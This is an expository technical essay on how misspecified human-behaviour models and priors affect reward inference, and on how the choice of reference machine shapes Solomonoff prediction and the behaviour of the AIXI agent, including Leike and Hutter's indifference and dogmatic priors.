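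These are worst-case results, so a single bad reward function is enough to break the guarantee. Hardly anyone has a reward function that gives 180 points for entering a café and takes away 190 for going on to work, so a sensible prior would give it almost no weight. A good prior can therefore protect the learner from some errors in its behaviour model. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, provided the set still includes the true one.

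### A bound on the damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with a negative result but reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their learner picks the reward parameters θ̃ that make the observed behaviour most probable, which is a MAP estimate under a uniform prior. They measure the human model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of its predictions from the person's real behaviour, and the learner's error by the squared distance between θ̃ and the true parameters θ*.

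For any problem with continuous actions and any data set, the paper constructs a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the learner's model in every state, and whose most likely actions are the ones in the data. Even so, the learner's squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The paper calls such errors arbitrarily large, which is literally true only if the range of candidates has no limit.

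In Hong and colleagues' example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a person with θ near 0 prefers low numbers. This person also has a quirk that makes numbers in a tiny interval around 1 a billion times more likely. The learner sees the action 1 and wrongly infers that θ is near 1. Constructing such a quirk requires knowing the data in advance, as does constructing the model that Owhadi and colleagues built around a narrow gap. Hong and colleagues think such a quirk is unlikely in practice.

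Their positive result needs two assumptions. One set of parameters must fit the data best, and the policies must be strongly log-concave, meaning that the log probability of every action curves downwards in θ at a rate of at least c. Then

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the average divergence over the states that the person visits, given her true reward.

With unlimited data, no model can fit the person's behaviour better than the true distribution does, so θ̃ fits better than θ* by at most D. Strong log-concavity means the fit falls by at least (c/2) × ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² from θ̃ to θ*. The squared distance between them is therefore at most 2D/c.

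Strong log-concavity is a restrictive assumption. On the commuter's grey mornings, the log likelihood is flat between R₁ and R₃, so c is zero. The assumption therefore rules out the kind of ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's examples. It can also fail when the reward has a single parameter. For example, Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid on which going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

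They also bound D for particular biases. If a person misjudges the transition probabilities by at most Δ in total for any action, D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ / (1 − γ)².

In the paper's gridworlds, which have five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, an error of 0.01 gives a limit of 1,000 nats. The formula shows that the damage shrinks with the bias, but the limit is far too loose to certify a real system.

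The experiments gave more reassuring results than the formula. On three grids of 8 × 4 cells, the learner had to infer how much a distant goal was worth to a simulated person who could also stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time, and the simulated people either underestimated this risk or discounted the future too heavily. In both cases, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

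The team then collected demonstrations of Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft game, from ten people. They underestimated gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The learner had to infer where the landing pad was, and its error shrank steadily as the researchers moved its model of the players' behaviour from near-perfect play towards a policy trained to imitate them.

In each experiment, however, the learner already knew everything about the reward except one number. Such a very strong and accurate reward prior leaves little room for a reward like the café's 180 points. This explains much of the difference in tone between the two papers. Skalse and Abate ask whether any reward function could mislead the learner, while Hong and colleagues ask how large the error is on average once there is enough data to determine one answer.

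Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two reward functions with tiny values can be close together yet rank all policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues concede that some test environments would amplify even a small disagreement between the true and inferred rewards.

### Simulated people with known faults

Chan and colleagues simulated people with many kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism, the illusion of control and loss aversion. They produced each one by changing one part of the equation that a perfect planner would solve. The learner applied Bayes' rule exactly to 64 candidate reward functions in 20 random decision problems. They scored it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. A learner that ignored the behaviour and kept a uniform prior would score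 ln 64 = 4.16.

When the learner knew how a person was irrational, the person's behaviour often revealed more about their reward function than perfectly rational behaviour would. This was true for at least one setting of every type of irrationality except loss aversion. In a driving simulator with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly whichever reward function they had, so the learner's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 of a uniform prior. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the log loss fell to 0.690.

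Treating irrational people as Boltzmann-rational increased the learner's log loss by much more than the loss varied between types of irrationality. The learner's beliefs about the reward could even score worse than its prior. An agent acting on the inferred reward wouldn't necessarily act worse than one acting on the prior, though, because log loss heavily penalizes confident errors.

In many cases, a learner with an approximate model of a person's irrationality did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This was true of a learner given the type of irrationality but not its degree, and of one that modeled a person as discounting the future too heavily when she in fact ignored everything beyond a fixed horizon.

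A learner can also be wrong about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper pack with more peanuts in it. If a robot assumes she saw both, it will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

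The experiments tested these errors on four grids where reaching the goal was worth 2 points. Regret here is the true reward the robot loses by assuming the wrong set of options instead of the right one. Negative regret means the error helped.

| Did the person have the best option? | The robot's assumed set, compared with the real one | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
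| Yes | Adds options she lacked | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options she lacked | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the robot did. In the last row, the worst of the 24 trials had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half the mean. Errors of this kind can make the person's choice look like the worst one available, so the robot infers the opposite of what she wants.

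The first two rows mirror each other because, as Freedman and colleagues proved, the expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each set is equally likely to be the real one. They suggest erring towards a large assumed set, which makes the worst kind of error rarer. That advice wouldn't help the peanut shopper, whose robot had already assumed too large a set.

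### Learning how people choose

A learner could infer the behaviour model along with the reward instead of assuming it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network that learns to plan as the demonstrator does. This still requires some further assumption, because every reward function fits the demonstrator's behaviour if any planner is possible, as Armstrong and Mindermann had proved. In one version, the network first trained on 7,000 policies with known rewards. In another, it was given no rewards but started out as a near-optimal planner.

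The twelve simulated demonstrators included perfect, short-sighted, overconfident, and underconfident planners, and noisy versions of each. The first three columns of figures show the share of the maximum true reward that an agent obtained by planning with the inferred reward. The last column shows how often the learner predicted a perfect planner's moves on grids with new walls.

| Learner | All demonstrators | Perfect planner | Boltzmann-rational | Moves predicted |
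|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect choice | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% | 61.3% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% | 59.8% |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% | 62.0% |
| Learns both, from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% | 63.6% |
| Learns both, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Assumes near-perfect choice, plans exactly | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% | 25.7% |

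Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only with known rewards or a near-optimal start. Without either, the learner predicted moves best but recovered almost none of the reward, presumably because the flexible planner had absorbed what the demonstrators wanted as well as how they planned. The exact planner predicted moves worst but recovered nearly all the reward when the demonstrator was perfect. Moves on these grids are hard to predict because many are equally good, but the contrast is another reason not to judge an inferred reward by its predictions.

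The effect of wrongly assuming near-perfect choice depended heavily on the demonstrator's bias. With exact planning, a learner that made this assumption still got 96 to 99 per cent of the reward when demonstrators were over- or underconfident or discounted the future inconsistently, and 87.5 per cent when they were short-sighted. It got only 8.7 per cent when the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square still shows the learner where it is.

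*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example, using data from 52 real people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Its learner allows people to plan further ahead in some situations than in others. It correctly predicted 64.7 per cent of actions on the road and 71.8 per cent on the highway, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for a standard learner that assumes unlimited foresight. The two learners inferred consistent rewards, so correcting the assumption about foresight improved the predictions without much changing what people seemed to want. Both learners could still share some other error.

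Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, use no behaviour model. They train a network to map behaviour directly to rewards, using examples where the rewards are known. In their main robotics experiments, the network learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. They score the resulting policies by how close the robot gets to the goal, where 1 means reaching it and 0 means getting no closer.

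In one test, the robot had to pick up and place an object after seeing only gestures towards the goal. It scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a robot trained on the true reward, while methods that imitate the demonstrator scored zero or less. In another, the demonstrator circled the wrong place. The robot scored 0.93 for reaching and 0.78 for picking and placing, but these scores fell to 0.50 and 0.02 with only 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the method recovered nearly all the reward from every type of demonstrator.

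Schwarzer and colleagues also proved that the inferred reward converges to the posterior mean as the training data grows, provided that the network is flexible enough to represent that mean, training finds the best fit, and the examples come from the same distribution as the behaviour the network is later applied to. The prior is the mix of tasks in the training data, so a designer who collects unrepresentative examples gets both a wrong reward prior and a wrong behaviour model.

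Collecting representative examples from people is also hard. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because finding out what a real person wants already requires assumptions about how their behaviour or answers reflect it. Schwarzer and colleagues took their rewards from a simulator.

### The two errors on one scale

None of these studies tests all four combinations of right or wrong reward prior and right or wrong behaviour model using the same measure of error. Chan and colleagues come closest, but they compare learning under a wrong behaviour model with relying on a correct prior and no evidence, so their result doesn't show how much error a wrong prior would have caused.

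Choi and Kim's grids allow a rough comparison. In the grid with 576 weights, correcting the prior cut the value loss of the MAP estimate by 0.66. Keeping a Gaussian prior but replacing the Boltzmann likelihood with maximum margin planning's measure of fit raised the value loss by 13.3, a change about twenty times as large. The methods may differ in other ways too, and the margin criterion is not a serious account of how anyone chooses.

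In Villin and Dimitrakakis's games, by contrast, the width of the reward prior mattered far more than the prior on β. But Skalse and Abate proved that β is the only part of the Boltzmann model that can be wrong without changing how the inferred reward ranks policies. An error about foresight, or about which options a person noticed, can change that ranking.

The amount of data also matters. A wrong reward prior shifts the log-odds against the truth by a fixed amount, but a wrong behaviour model can add to the error with every observation. In the lunch example, a prior of 100 to 1 against the truth shifts the log-odds by 4.6 nats, and assuming unlimited foresight shifts them by more than that in an average day. With few observations, or with a behaviour model that is wrong only about β, the reward prior can easily be the bigger problem.

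Chan and colleagues' random problems would suit a direct test, since exact inference over 64 reward functions takes little computation. A researcher could give the learner a skewed prior, a wrong behaviour model, both or neither, and record the log loss and the true reward the resulting policy earns as the number of observations grows.

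## How far do a Solomonoff agent's predictions depend on its reference machine?

The learners in those experiments all chose from a list of hypotheses written by a person, and such a list can leave out the truth. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that includes every hypothesis a computer can express. It gives some weight to every program that could have produced the evidence, and more weight to shorter programs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that Solomonoff solved the problem of how to reason from experience. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the designer has to choose a language before any hypothesis has a weight.

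### Five programs in two languages

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other one if its input begins with a description of the machine to imitate. In effect it is a programming language, and its programs are strings of bits. The reference machine, U, is the universal machine on which the designer measures the length of programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x:

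K(x; U) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row, which a very short program can print, with a thousand random digits, which a program would have to list in full.

The Solomonoff prior of a string b adds up the weights of all the programs whose output begins with b:

λ(b; U) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

The sum λ(b; U) leaves out programs that extend a shorter program that already prints b. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, suggests thinking of λ(b; U) as roughly the chance that U prints b when its input is random. After seeing b, the agent's probability that the next bit is 1 is λ(b1; U) / λ(b; U). Because some programs stop printing, the probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1, and Neth describes a way to rescale them.

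Two machines with only five programs each can show how the language matters, though they are far from universal. Each program prints an endless record of the commuter's mornings, with 1 for an umbrella and 0 for none. The machines, U and V, run the same five programs but assign them different codes.

| Record | Code on U | Weight on U | Code on V | Weight on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1111 1111, then always 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1111 | 1/16 |
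| B: 0000 0000, then always 0 | 10 | 1/4 | 1110 | 1/16 |
| C: 1010 1010, and so on | 110 | 1/8 | 110 | 1/8 |
| D: 1110 1110, and so on | 1110 | 1/16 | 10 | 1/4 |
| E: 1111 0000, then always 0 | 1111 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/2 |

After four umbrellas in a row, only A and E still fit. The prior of 1111 is 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 on both machines. An agent that uses U assigns probability (1/2) / (9/16) = 8/9 to an umbrella on the fifth morning, and an agent that uses V assigns 1/9. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. The fifth morning rules out either A or E, and from then on the two agents agree.

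Neth gives a similar example with a long run of zeros and calls a machine like V "gruesome". The name comes from Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed.

### What a compiler costs

Real universal machines have infinitely many programs, but there is a limit to how far any two of them can disagree about complexity. Because U is universal, some fixed string q makes it behave like V, so that U(qp) = V(p) for every program p. This string is a compiler, or more exactly an interpreter. Let c be its length in bits. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then qp outputs x on U, so

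K(x; U) ≤ K(x; V) + c

The same step works for the prior. Each program p that adds 2^(−length(p)) to a string's weight on V has a counterpart qp that adds 2^(−c − length(p)) on U, so

λ(b; U) ≥ 2^(−c) × λ(b; V)

A compiler in the other direction, of length c′, gives the same inequalities with U and V swapped. This result is the invariance theorem. The constants c and c′ depend only on the two machines, not on the string.

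The odds between two hypotheses can change more than either weight, because one weight can rise while the other falls. In the five-program example, no weight changes by more than a factor of 8, but the odds of A against E go from 8:1 to 1:8, a factor of 64. For universal machines, the odds can change by at most a factor of 2^(c + c′).

If both compilers are 100 bits long, the odds can differ by a factor of up to 2^200, or about 10⁶⁰. Evidence worth one bit per observation offsets a difference that large after 200 observations. The commuter's choices on grey mornings provide an average of 0.79 bits in favour of R₁ over R₂, so about 250 mornings would be enough. Those mornings provide no evidence to separate R₁ from R₃, so the odds between those two would always depend on the choice of machine. An agent whose own actions determine what it observes may also never collect the 200 bits.

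### Solomonoff's error bound

Suppose that a program of K bits prints the record x₁x₂x₃… that the agent is observing. The agent's prior for any opening stretch of the record is then at least 2^(−K). That prior is also (at most) the product of the probabilities that the agent gives to each bit in turn, so taking logarithms gives

Σₜ −log₂ λ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁; U) ≤ K

Whenever the agent gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, the sum grows by at least 1, so this can happen at most K times, however long the record is. Rathmanner and Hutter state the bound as a limit on how far the agent's probabilities for the true bits fall short of 1. These shortfalls add up to at most K ln 2, or about 0.69K.

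People are not that predictable, and in 1978 Solomonoff proved a version for random processes. If μ is any computable probability distribution and a runs over the possible next observations, then

E[ Σₜ Σₐ (λ(a | past; U) − μ(a | past))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + a constant

The agent's forecasts therefore converge to the true probabilities. Moving to another machine with a 200-bit compiler can raise K(μ) by 200, which raises the limit on total squared error by up to 139. That allows about 6,900 more umbrella forecasts that are each wrong by ten percentage points, or one every morning for nineteen years. This is a worst case, but it shows that the same 200 bits can matter little when each observation is informative, but a lot when the errors are small enough to persist for years.

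### How long real compilers are

*Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) presents very compact interpreters for two minimal programming languages. In one of them, combinatory logic, a program consists of a few basic operations, called combinators, applied to one another. *Combinator Golf* (Lynn) lists Tromp's record for an interpreter of binary combinatory logic written in combinatory logic as 263 bits, and shortens it to 236 bits by using six combinators instead of two. Each of these interpreters runs the language it is written in, so the figures are only a rough guide to the length of a compiler between two different languages. Still, they suggest that a few hundred bits is a realistic constant for minimal languages.

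Programs in a more conventional language can be much longer. Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernandez-Quiroz (2024), in *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity*, designed a reference machine called IMP2, whose programs have ordinary assignments, loops and conditions. They number all possible programs, and a program's number determines its length in bits. An instruction that sets a variable to 5 is number 1,405, which takes 21 bits. A short program that multiplies 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 has a 90-digit number, which takes almost 600 bits.

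Most of those 600 bits arise because the numbering roughly doubles a long program's length when one more short instruction is put in front of it. IMP2 therefore gives a hypothesis with several steps in a row a far lower prior probability than a machine where each step adds a fixed number of bits would. Nobody intended this penalty as a claim about the world, but an agent that used IMP2 as its reference machine would treat it as one.

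### Changing the machine on short strings

*Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014), a paper on measuring the complexity of short strings, points out that the invariance theorem gives no reason to expect different measures to rank such strings in the same order. Researchers have tested this by running huge numbers of small programs, counting how often each string comes out, and treating the most frequent strings as simple.

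Leyva-Acosta and colleagues ran every IMP2 program of up to 40 bits, about 2.2 trillion programs. These produced only 145 different strings, none longer than 7 bits. An earlier experiment with 26.6 trillion small Turing machines had produced 99,608 strings, including every possible string of up to 12 bits. Agreement between the complexity estimates from IMP2 and those from Turing machines varied widely with the range of strings compared. Leyva-Acosta and colleagues suggest that for some languages, the estimates may stabilize only with a much larger set of programs.

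In *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World* (2009), Zenil and Delahaye compared 2,000 Turing machines with 2,000 cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update by the same local rule. They ran each for 100 steps, cut the output into short strings and ranked the strings by frequency. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.37 for strings of 4 bits, 0 for 6 bits and 0.03 for 7 bits. Their 2007 paper, *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences*, had described the outputs of the two kinds of machine as strongly correlated.

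The low correlations probably exaggerate the disagreement. Among the 4-bit strings from cellular automata, 0000 and 1111 made up 69 per cent of the output. The other fourteen each made up between 1.6 and 3.3 per cent, so tiny differences in frequency determined most of the ranking. These experiments also count the outputs of many small machines, whereas a Solomonoff prior comes from a single universal one.

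The choice of reference machine would matter less for longer strings, but nobody can say in general how long is long enough. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) warns that the constant in the invariance theorem can be arbitrarily large, and that the theorem gives no way to tell when complexities have become stable.

### A machine for every conclusion

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) gives an example of how large the constant can get. A coin is tossed a million times, and the result is called s. On an ordinary machine U, the probability of s is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s if its input is 0, and passes the rest of the input to U if the first bit is 1. This machine is also universal, because it can do everything U can do with one extra bit of input. Yet on this machine the probability of s is more than one half.

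The same trick can produce any prediction. Suppose the agent has observed x, and someone wants it to expect y next. They can build a machine that prints x followed by y on input 0, and that runs U on any input that starts with 1. The special program has a weight of 1/2, and all the other programs that fit x have a combined weight of λ(x; U)/2. The agent's probability for y is therefore at least

1 / (1 + λ(x; U))

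If λ(x; U) is one in a million, the agent is 99.9999 per cent sure of y. A longer record makes λ(x; U) smaller, so a machine built around a longer record makes the agent more certain.

With enough evidence, the predictions from any two reference machines will come to agree, but no fixed amount of evidence is enough for every pair of machines.

Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as a "philosophical nuisance". They also suggest putting everything the agent already knows, up to the whole of science, before the new data. If somebody rigged the machine without accounting for that knowledge, the rigging fails, because the machine's special string no longer matches the beginning of the record. Rigging a machine for the combined record would still work, but it requires knowing the data in advance.

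Predictions can also differ between machines that nobody designed to mislead the agent. Rathmanner and Hutter show that after n umbrellas in a row, a Solomonoff agent's probability of seeing no umbrella next is about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest description of n. This probability is slightly higher after 1,000,000 umbrellas than after 982,093, which has a longer description. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this as reasonable caution and point out that both probabilities are negligible. But description lengths depend on the machine, so a language built around powers of two could make the probability higher after 1,048,576 umbrellas than after a million.

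### The search for a natural machine

Müller's rigged machine seems unnatural, but it is hard to define what makes it so. Hutter proposes the short compiler assumption, that for any two natural machines, a short program on one can interpret all the programs of the other. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. If U is the agreed machine, the rigged machine fails this test, because U needs all million bits of s to imitate it.

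But the test needs an agreed machine to start from. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that there is none, and that picking the most natural one for this purpose would be circular. If the test started from the rigged machine, it would pass both that machine and U, because the rigged machine can imitate U with a single bit. They reply that the exact choice matters little in practice as long as the machine is intuitively natural.

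The same regress affects Lynn's interpreters. A designer could add a combinator that decodes and runs any program and give it a one-bit code, which would give the language a one-bit interpreter for itself. Lynn excludes this by allowing only combinators that are no more complex than one of the original two, but applying that rule already requires a way to measure complexity.

Müller tried to do without an agreed reference machine by comparing all universal machines with each other. He expected unnatural machines to be hard for others to imitate. His method uses a random walk that can start at any universal machine. At each step, the current machine reads one random bit, and the walk moves to the machine that handles the rest of the input, always staying among universal machines. The walk goes straight from the rigged machine to U, but returning takes about a million particular bits. The walk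 should therefore spend most of its time at natural machines, and the share of time it spends at each would be that machine's weight. Averaging the Solomonoff priors with these weights would give a prior that didn't depend on any particular machine.

Unfortunately, these long-run shares, which mathematicians call a stationary distribution, do not exist. Müller proved this by constructing a series of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. The chance of leaving the series at step i is 2^(−i), so the chance of never leaving it is

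(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.289

A walk that reaches M₁ therefore has at least a 29 per cent chance of never coming back. In the long run, the walk leaves every machine for good, so the fraction of time it spends at each one is zero. Müller compares the series to a computer virus.

A stationary distribution can exist if the walk includes only certain machines. In one of Müller's examples, a particular string in the input resets every machine to the same universal machine. But someone has to choose that string and that machine, and Müller proved that no such choice is unique. Given any set of machines with a stationary distribution, we can rename all their outputs in the same way, for example by swapping two strings. The renamed machines can imitate each other exactly as easily as before, so they also have a stationary distribution, but with the probabilities of the two strings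 swapped.

The five-program example contains a renaming of this kind, since V is U with A and E swapped and B and D swapped. A test based only on how easily machines imitate each other cannot rank a set of machines like U above the corresponding set of machines like V. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail for this reason. His argument is not a proof, since a test could also use facts about the world, such as which records commuters actually produce. But a designer who used those facts would be putting ordinary prior knowledge into the choice of machine.

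### Neth's dilemma

Critics of Solomonoff's approach object that the prior depends on the machine and that no computer can calculate it. Its defenders reply that the priors from different machines converge, and that computers can approximate them. Neth argues that the two replies undermine each other:

1. Any two Solomonoff priors give positive probability to the same events, because each is at least a fixed fraction of the other. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, their forecasts almost surely merge.
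2. No program can compute a Solomonoff prior.
3. A real agent therefore has to use a computable approximation.
4. Every computable prior gives probability zero to some sequence that a computer could produce.
5. Two approximations can give probability zero to different sequences, and then the condition for merging fails.
6. So the priors that are sure to converge are unusable, and the usable ones are not sure to converge.

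The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved the fourth step in 1963. A commuter could run a copy of the agent's program every evening and, the next morning, take whichever of two options the program gives the lower probability. Her record would be computable because the agent's forecasts are. By the argument behind the error bound, if the agent gave her record a prior weight w above zero, it could give her actual choice a probability of one half or less at most log₂(1/w) times. But it would do so every morning, so w must be zero. An agent with a different approximation might learn to predict her perfectly.

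Neth cites a 2018 result by Nielsen and Stewart on how severe the disagreement in the fifth step can be. It implies that when the condition fails, at least one of the priors gives positive probability to the two agents ending up in maximal disagreement as they see the same evidence.

However, the fifth step shows only that approximations can fail to converge. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a practical approximation, context tree weighting, that mixes a large but finite set of prediction rules, each looking back a limited number of steps. If two agents mix the same rules but encode them differently, both still give every rule some weight, so their forecasts merge. Neth replies that designers can force agreement this way only by ruling out some computable sequences in advance, which a universal prior was supposed to avoid. That would be acceptable for many purposes, but the guarantee would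 then come from the shared list of rules and no longer from Solomonoff's theory.

The designer also has to choose how to approximate the Solomonoff prior. Levin complexity, for example, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a program that runs for a million steps counts as about 20 bits longer. Stopping every program after a fixed time would produce a different prior from the same machine.

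Rathmanner and Hutter see no great difficulty in using an ideal that nobody can compute. They compare it to perfect chess, which is computable in principle but so far out of reach that programs have to approximate it anyway. Solomonoff likewise called the approach a "gold standard". Neth grants that such an ideal may have some value, but objects that it was attractive because it converges on every computable pattern, which no computable approximation does. According to Neth, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg also concluded that Putnam's argument still stands. Sterkenburg identified a further obstacle, which is that a program can approach the Solomonoff agent's forecasts in the limit but isn't guaranteed to get closer at each step.

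A defender could still say that the agent's real prior is Solomonoff's, and that the approximations are only tools for calculating and reporting it. Neth accepts that this would escape the dilemma, but doubts that a physical agent can have a prior it cannot compute. The disagreement then depends on what it means for an agent to have a prior. If the prior is whatever guides the agent's forecasts and choices, it has to be computable.

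## What does a bad prior do once the agent acts on it?

A forecaster gets feedback whatever it predicts. If a Solomonoff agent assigns a probability of 1/9 to the commuter taking her umbrella, it sees the next morning whether she took it. But an agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes. If a wrong belief stops it from opening a door, it never finds out what is behind it, so the belief stays as strong as it was at the start.

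### AIXI

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a Solomonoff agent that also acts. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are environments. An environment ν gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions. AIXI mixes all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight:

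ξ = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν

The agent always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ. A policy's value, V, is its expected discounted reward on a scale from 0 (no reward ever) to 1 (the highest reward at every step).

AIXI is therefore optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, this does not mean that AIXI earns the highest possible reward in every environment. The prior also depends on the reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) asked how badly AIXI can behave when that machine is chosen badly, and found that no counterpart of the invariance theorem protects it from such a choice.

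### Scrambled actions

Their first example is an agent with a lifetime of m steps and two possible actions, 0 and 1. They start with an ordinary machine U and build a second machine, U′, that treats the first m bits of every program as a key. Whenever a bit of the key is 1, U′ flips the agent's action at that step. It then runs the rest of the program on U with the altered actions:

U′(key followed by p, actions) = U(p, actions XOR key)

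Every key has the same weight, 2^(−m). If an environment on U gives 1 point for action 1 and nothing for action 0, half the keys on U′ reverse the two, so the agent expects half a point from either. The outcome may reveal the first bit of the key, but the next step uses a different bit, so the agent doesn't learn which action to take next. Whatever sequence of actions the agent chooses, the keys turn it into each of the 2^m possible sequences equally often, so the expected reward is the same for every choice.

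Leike and Hutter call the result the indifference prior. Every policy is optimal under it, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

The construction works only for a finite lifetime, and a longer lifetime needs a different machine. It also makes ordinary programs m bits longer, because each needs a key of m zeros. Such a machine would hurt a forecaster too, since Solomonoff's error bound guarantees little about the first m predictions when every program is longer than m bits. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that, in general, terrible decisions are compatible with Solomonoff's error bounds, because the bounds are finite but can be arbitrarily large. A large bound explains the harm from the indifference prior, but Leike and Hutter's second example causes harm even when the bound is small.

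### The dogmatic prior

Choose any computable policy π, such as "always pull the left lever". Leike and Hutter construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν starts paying zero and continues to do so for ever, which they call hell. They then mix ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε, so that the agent's probabilities are

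P(ν) = 1/(1 + ε) and P(ξ) = ε/(1 + ε)

This is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight through ξ.

While the agent follows π, every observation and reward has the same probability under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 at every step, and the probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). The commuter's R₁ and R₃ were indistinguishable in the same way on grey mornings, but this agent could find out which hypothesis is true at any moment by deviating from π.

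It has no reason to. If it departs from π, it gets nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ:

V(depart) ≤ 1/(1 + ε) × 0 + ε/(1 + ε) × 1 < ε

Following π has the same value under both hypotheses, so it is the only optimal choice whenever the agent expects more than ε from it.

With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent sure of ν and expects less than 0.01 from departing from its policy. Suppose that policy is to pull the left lever, which gives an average reward of 0.02, while the right lever gives 0.9. The agent will pull the left lever for ever, provided that bad luck never pushes the reward it expects from doing so below 0.01.

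Since ν and ξ agree on everything that happens under π, the dogmatic agent predicts the results of its own actions exactly as well as an agent that takes the same actions but believes in ξ alone. The machine behind the prior does not look extreme. With ε = 0.01, it needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs, because log₂ 100 is about 6.6. Those 7 bits would raise Solomonoff's limit on a forecaster's total squared error by about 5. The compiler in the other direction must include a description of π, which is short if π is simple. A test of naturalness that requires only short compilers could therefore accept this machine.

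Leike and Hutter apply the theorem to an agent that earns 1 point for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right, the dogmatic agent gets a third of the bits right forever, while guessing at random would get half. Because the agent learns to forecast its own rewards, it can be almost certain that the bit it is about to announce is wrong and still announce it, because it expects worse results after announcing the right one.

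*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI and related agents, includes a small example of this problem. An agent stands in the corner of a grid and believes that the neighbouring squares are probably traps, which would lose it 5 points a step forever. Staying in the corner loses it 1 point a step. There are no traps, but the agent stays in the corner for the whole simulation and never collects a positive reward. The prior was set by hand in a simple model, so the demonstration shows that a prior can have this effect, but not how often an ordinary prior would.

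### Measures of success that share the problem

One might hope to identify bad priors by testing the agents that use them. The Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy is its value averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) × V(π in ν)

AIXI gets the highest possible score on a test that weights environments the same way AIXI does, but those weights depend on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on a test with different weights. They also prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a test on which it scores almost as high as any policy can.

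A simple rigged test gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to an environment in which the first action decides all later reward. One action leads to a reward of 1 for ever and the other to a reward of 0 for ever, so every policy scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. To make a particular AIXI look stupid, the tester only has to look up its first action and make that the one that leads to 0.

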